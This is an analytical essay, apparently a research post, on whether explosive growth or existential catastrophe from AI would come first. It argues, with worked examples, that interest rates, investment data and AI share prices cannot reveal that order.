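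None of these researchers asked how likely a catastrophe would be if growth exploded, or which would come first, and there seems to be no published forecast of either. The closest thing is the unfinished bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether a year of 10% growth would come before the end of the world.

Separate probabilities can't fill this gap. Suppose three people each give growth a 30% chance of exploding this century and existential catastrophe a 10% chance:

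| What happens | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth explodes, then catastrophe | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Catastrophe, then growth explodes | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Growth explodes, no catastrophe | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Catastrophe, growth never explodes | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Neither | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Ana, Ben and Chloe would give the same answers to a survey that asked only for the probability of each event. Ana and Ben would also both answer one in three if asked for the chance of catastrophe if growth explodes. A better question is how likely catastrophe is to come *before* growth first exceeds 30% a year. Ana would say 0%, while Ben and Chloe would say 10%.

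### Why interest rates can't show the order

In the 2024 working paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if investors expected AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) had also predicted high interest rates in both cases, and took their absence as a sign that investors thought AI with either effect was unlikely.

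The reason is that people save in order to spend later. If they expect to be much richer in ten years, an extra dollar then will matter less to them, so they save less and borrow more now. If they expect to be dead in ten years, saving is pointless. In both cases there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to pay more for it. A standard approximation is

real interest rate = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*,

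where *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* is the coefficient of risk aversion from the risk models, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, very different expectations lead to the same rate:

| Expected growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 0% | 6% |
| 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 3.5% | 1.5% | 6% |

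High interest rates wouldn't show whether explosive growth or extinction would come first either. Suppose investors expect five years of 5% growth without danger, followed by five years of 2% growth with a 3% yearly chance of extinction. The formula gives 6% in all ten years, and it would still do so if the two periods were swapped. Rates could also rise simply because companies were borrowing heavily to build chip factories and power stations.

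Actual rates are not high. If investors were sure of 30% growth, the formula would put the real rate at 31%, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's rating for the ten-year rate is neutral. Investors evidently aren't confident of either explosive growth or extinction within ten years. They may still think both are possible, because uncertainty leads people to save more, which lowers rates. Someone who expects AI to make the world rich but take their job also has a reason to save more.

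A loss of control might not affect interest rates at all. If people expected to go on living comfortably after the point of no return, they would have the same reasons to save as before.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond investors reacted to major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term interest rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. By the formula above, investors might have come to expect less growth or become less worried about extinction, so a fall in rates is as hard to interpret as a rise.

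### What investment and share prices imply

Company spending gives a more direct estimate of expected growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) examine the boom in capital spending by large technology companies. If the companies expect at least to break even, they must expect a large rise in productivity. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a jump of about 2.7-fold in the AI sector's productivity would justify the spending.

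That jump alone would add 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. In the most extreme case, the total gain is 58 points according to the abstract, but about 40 according to the introduction.

These are cumulative figures. Spread over four years, on top of ordinary growth of 2.5%, they work out as follows:

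| Extra output by 2030 | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 3.6% |
| 40 points | 11% |
| 58 points | 14% |

Even the highest average is about half the explosive threshold. But if growth stayed at 3.6% a year for the first two years, reaching the 58-point total would require growth of about 25% a year in the last two, which is close to the threshold.

The estimate depends on the companies being right, and they could be investing in a bubble. Wachter and Wachter also assumed the 50% chance to represent maximum uncertainty, rather than estimating it from data. Their model has no catastrophes, so it can't show whether explosive growth or a catastrophe would come first. In the model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the future is so uncertain. Low rates are therefore weak evidence that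 investors expect ordinary growth.

Growth and extinction push share prices in opposite directions, unlike interest rates. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote mostly from Chen's outline, models investors who fear that AI will make the economy much larger but leave them poorer. In the main example, total consumption jumps by 50% while a typical household's falls by 25%. AI shares would gain value when the household needed money, so investors pay extra for them as insurance. With a 1% chance of such a jump, the ratio of price to dividends is roughly twice as high for AI shares as for other shares. A higher chance of extinction shrinks this premium, because the insurance is worthless if the investors die.

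In principle, AI share prices could contain information about whether explosive growth or extinction would come first. A share might, for example, pay $1 a year until growth explodes and $10 a year afterwards. If growth explodes after five years and everyone dies after ten, the share pays $55 in total. If everyone dies after five years and growth never explodes, it pays $5. Ignoring interest, an investor who thought the two equally likely would pay $30. An investor who was sure growth would come first, but expected the dividend to rise only to $5, would also pay $30, so the price doesn't show which belief investors hold. And if people lost control of AI but dividends kept arriving, shareholders might see no reason to sell.
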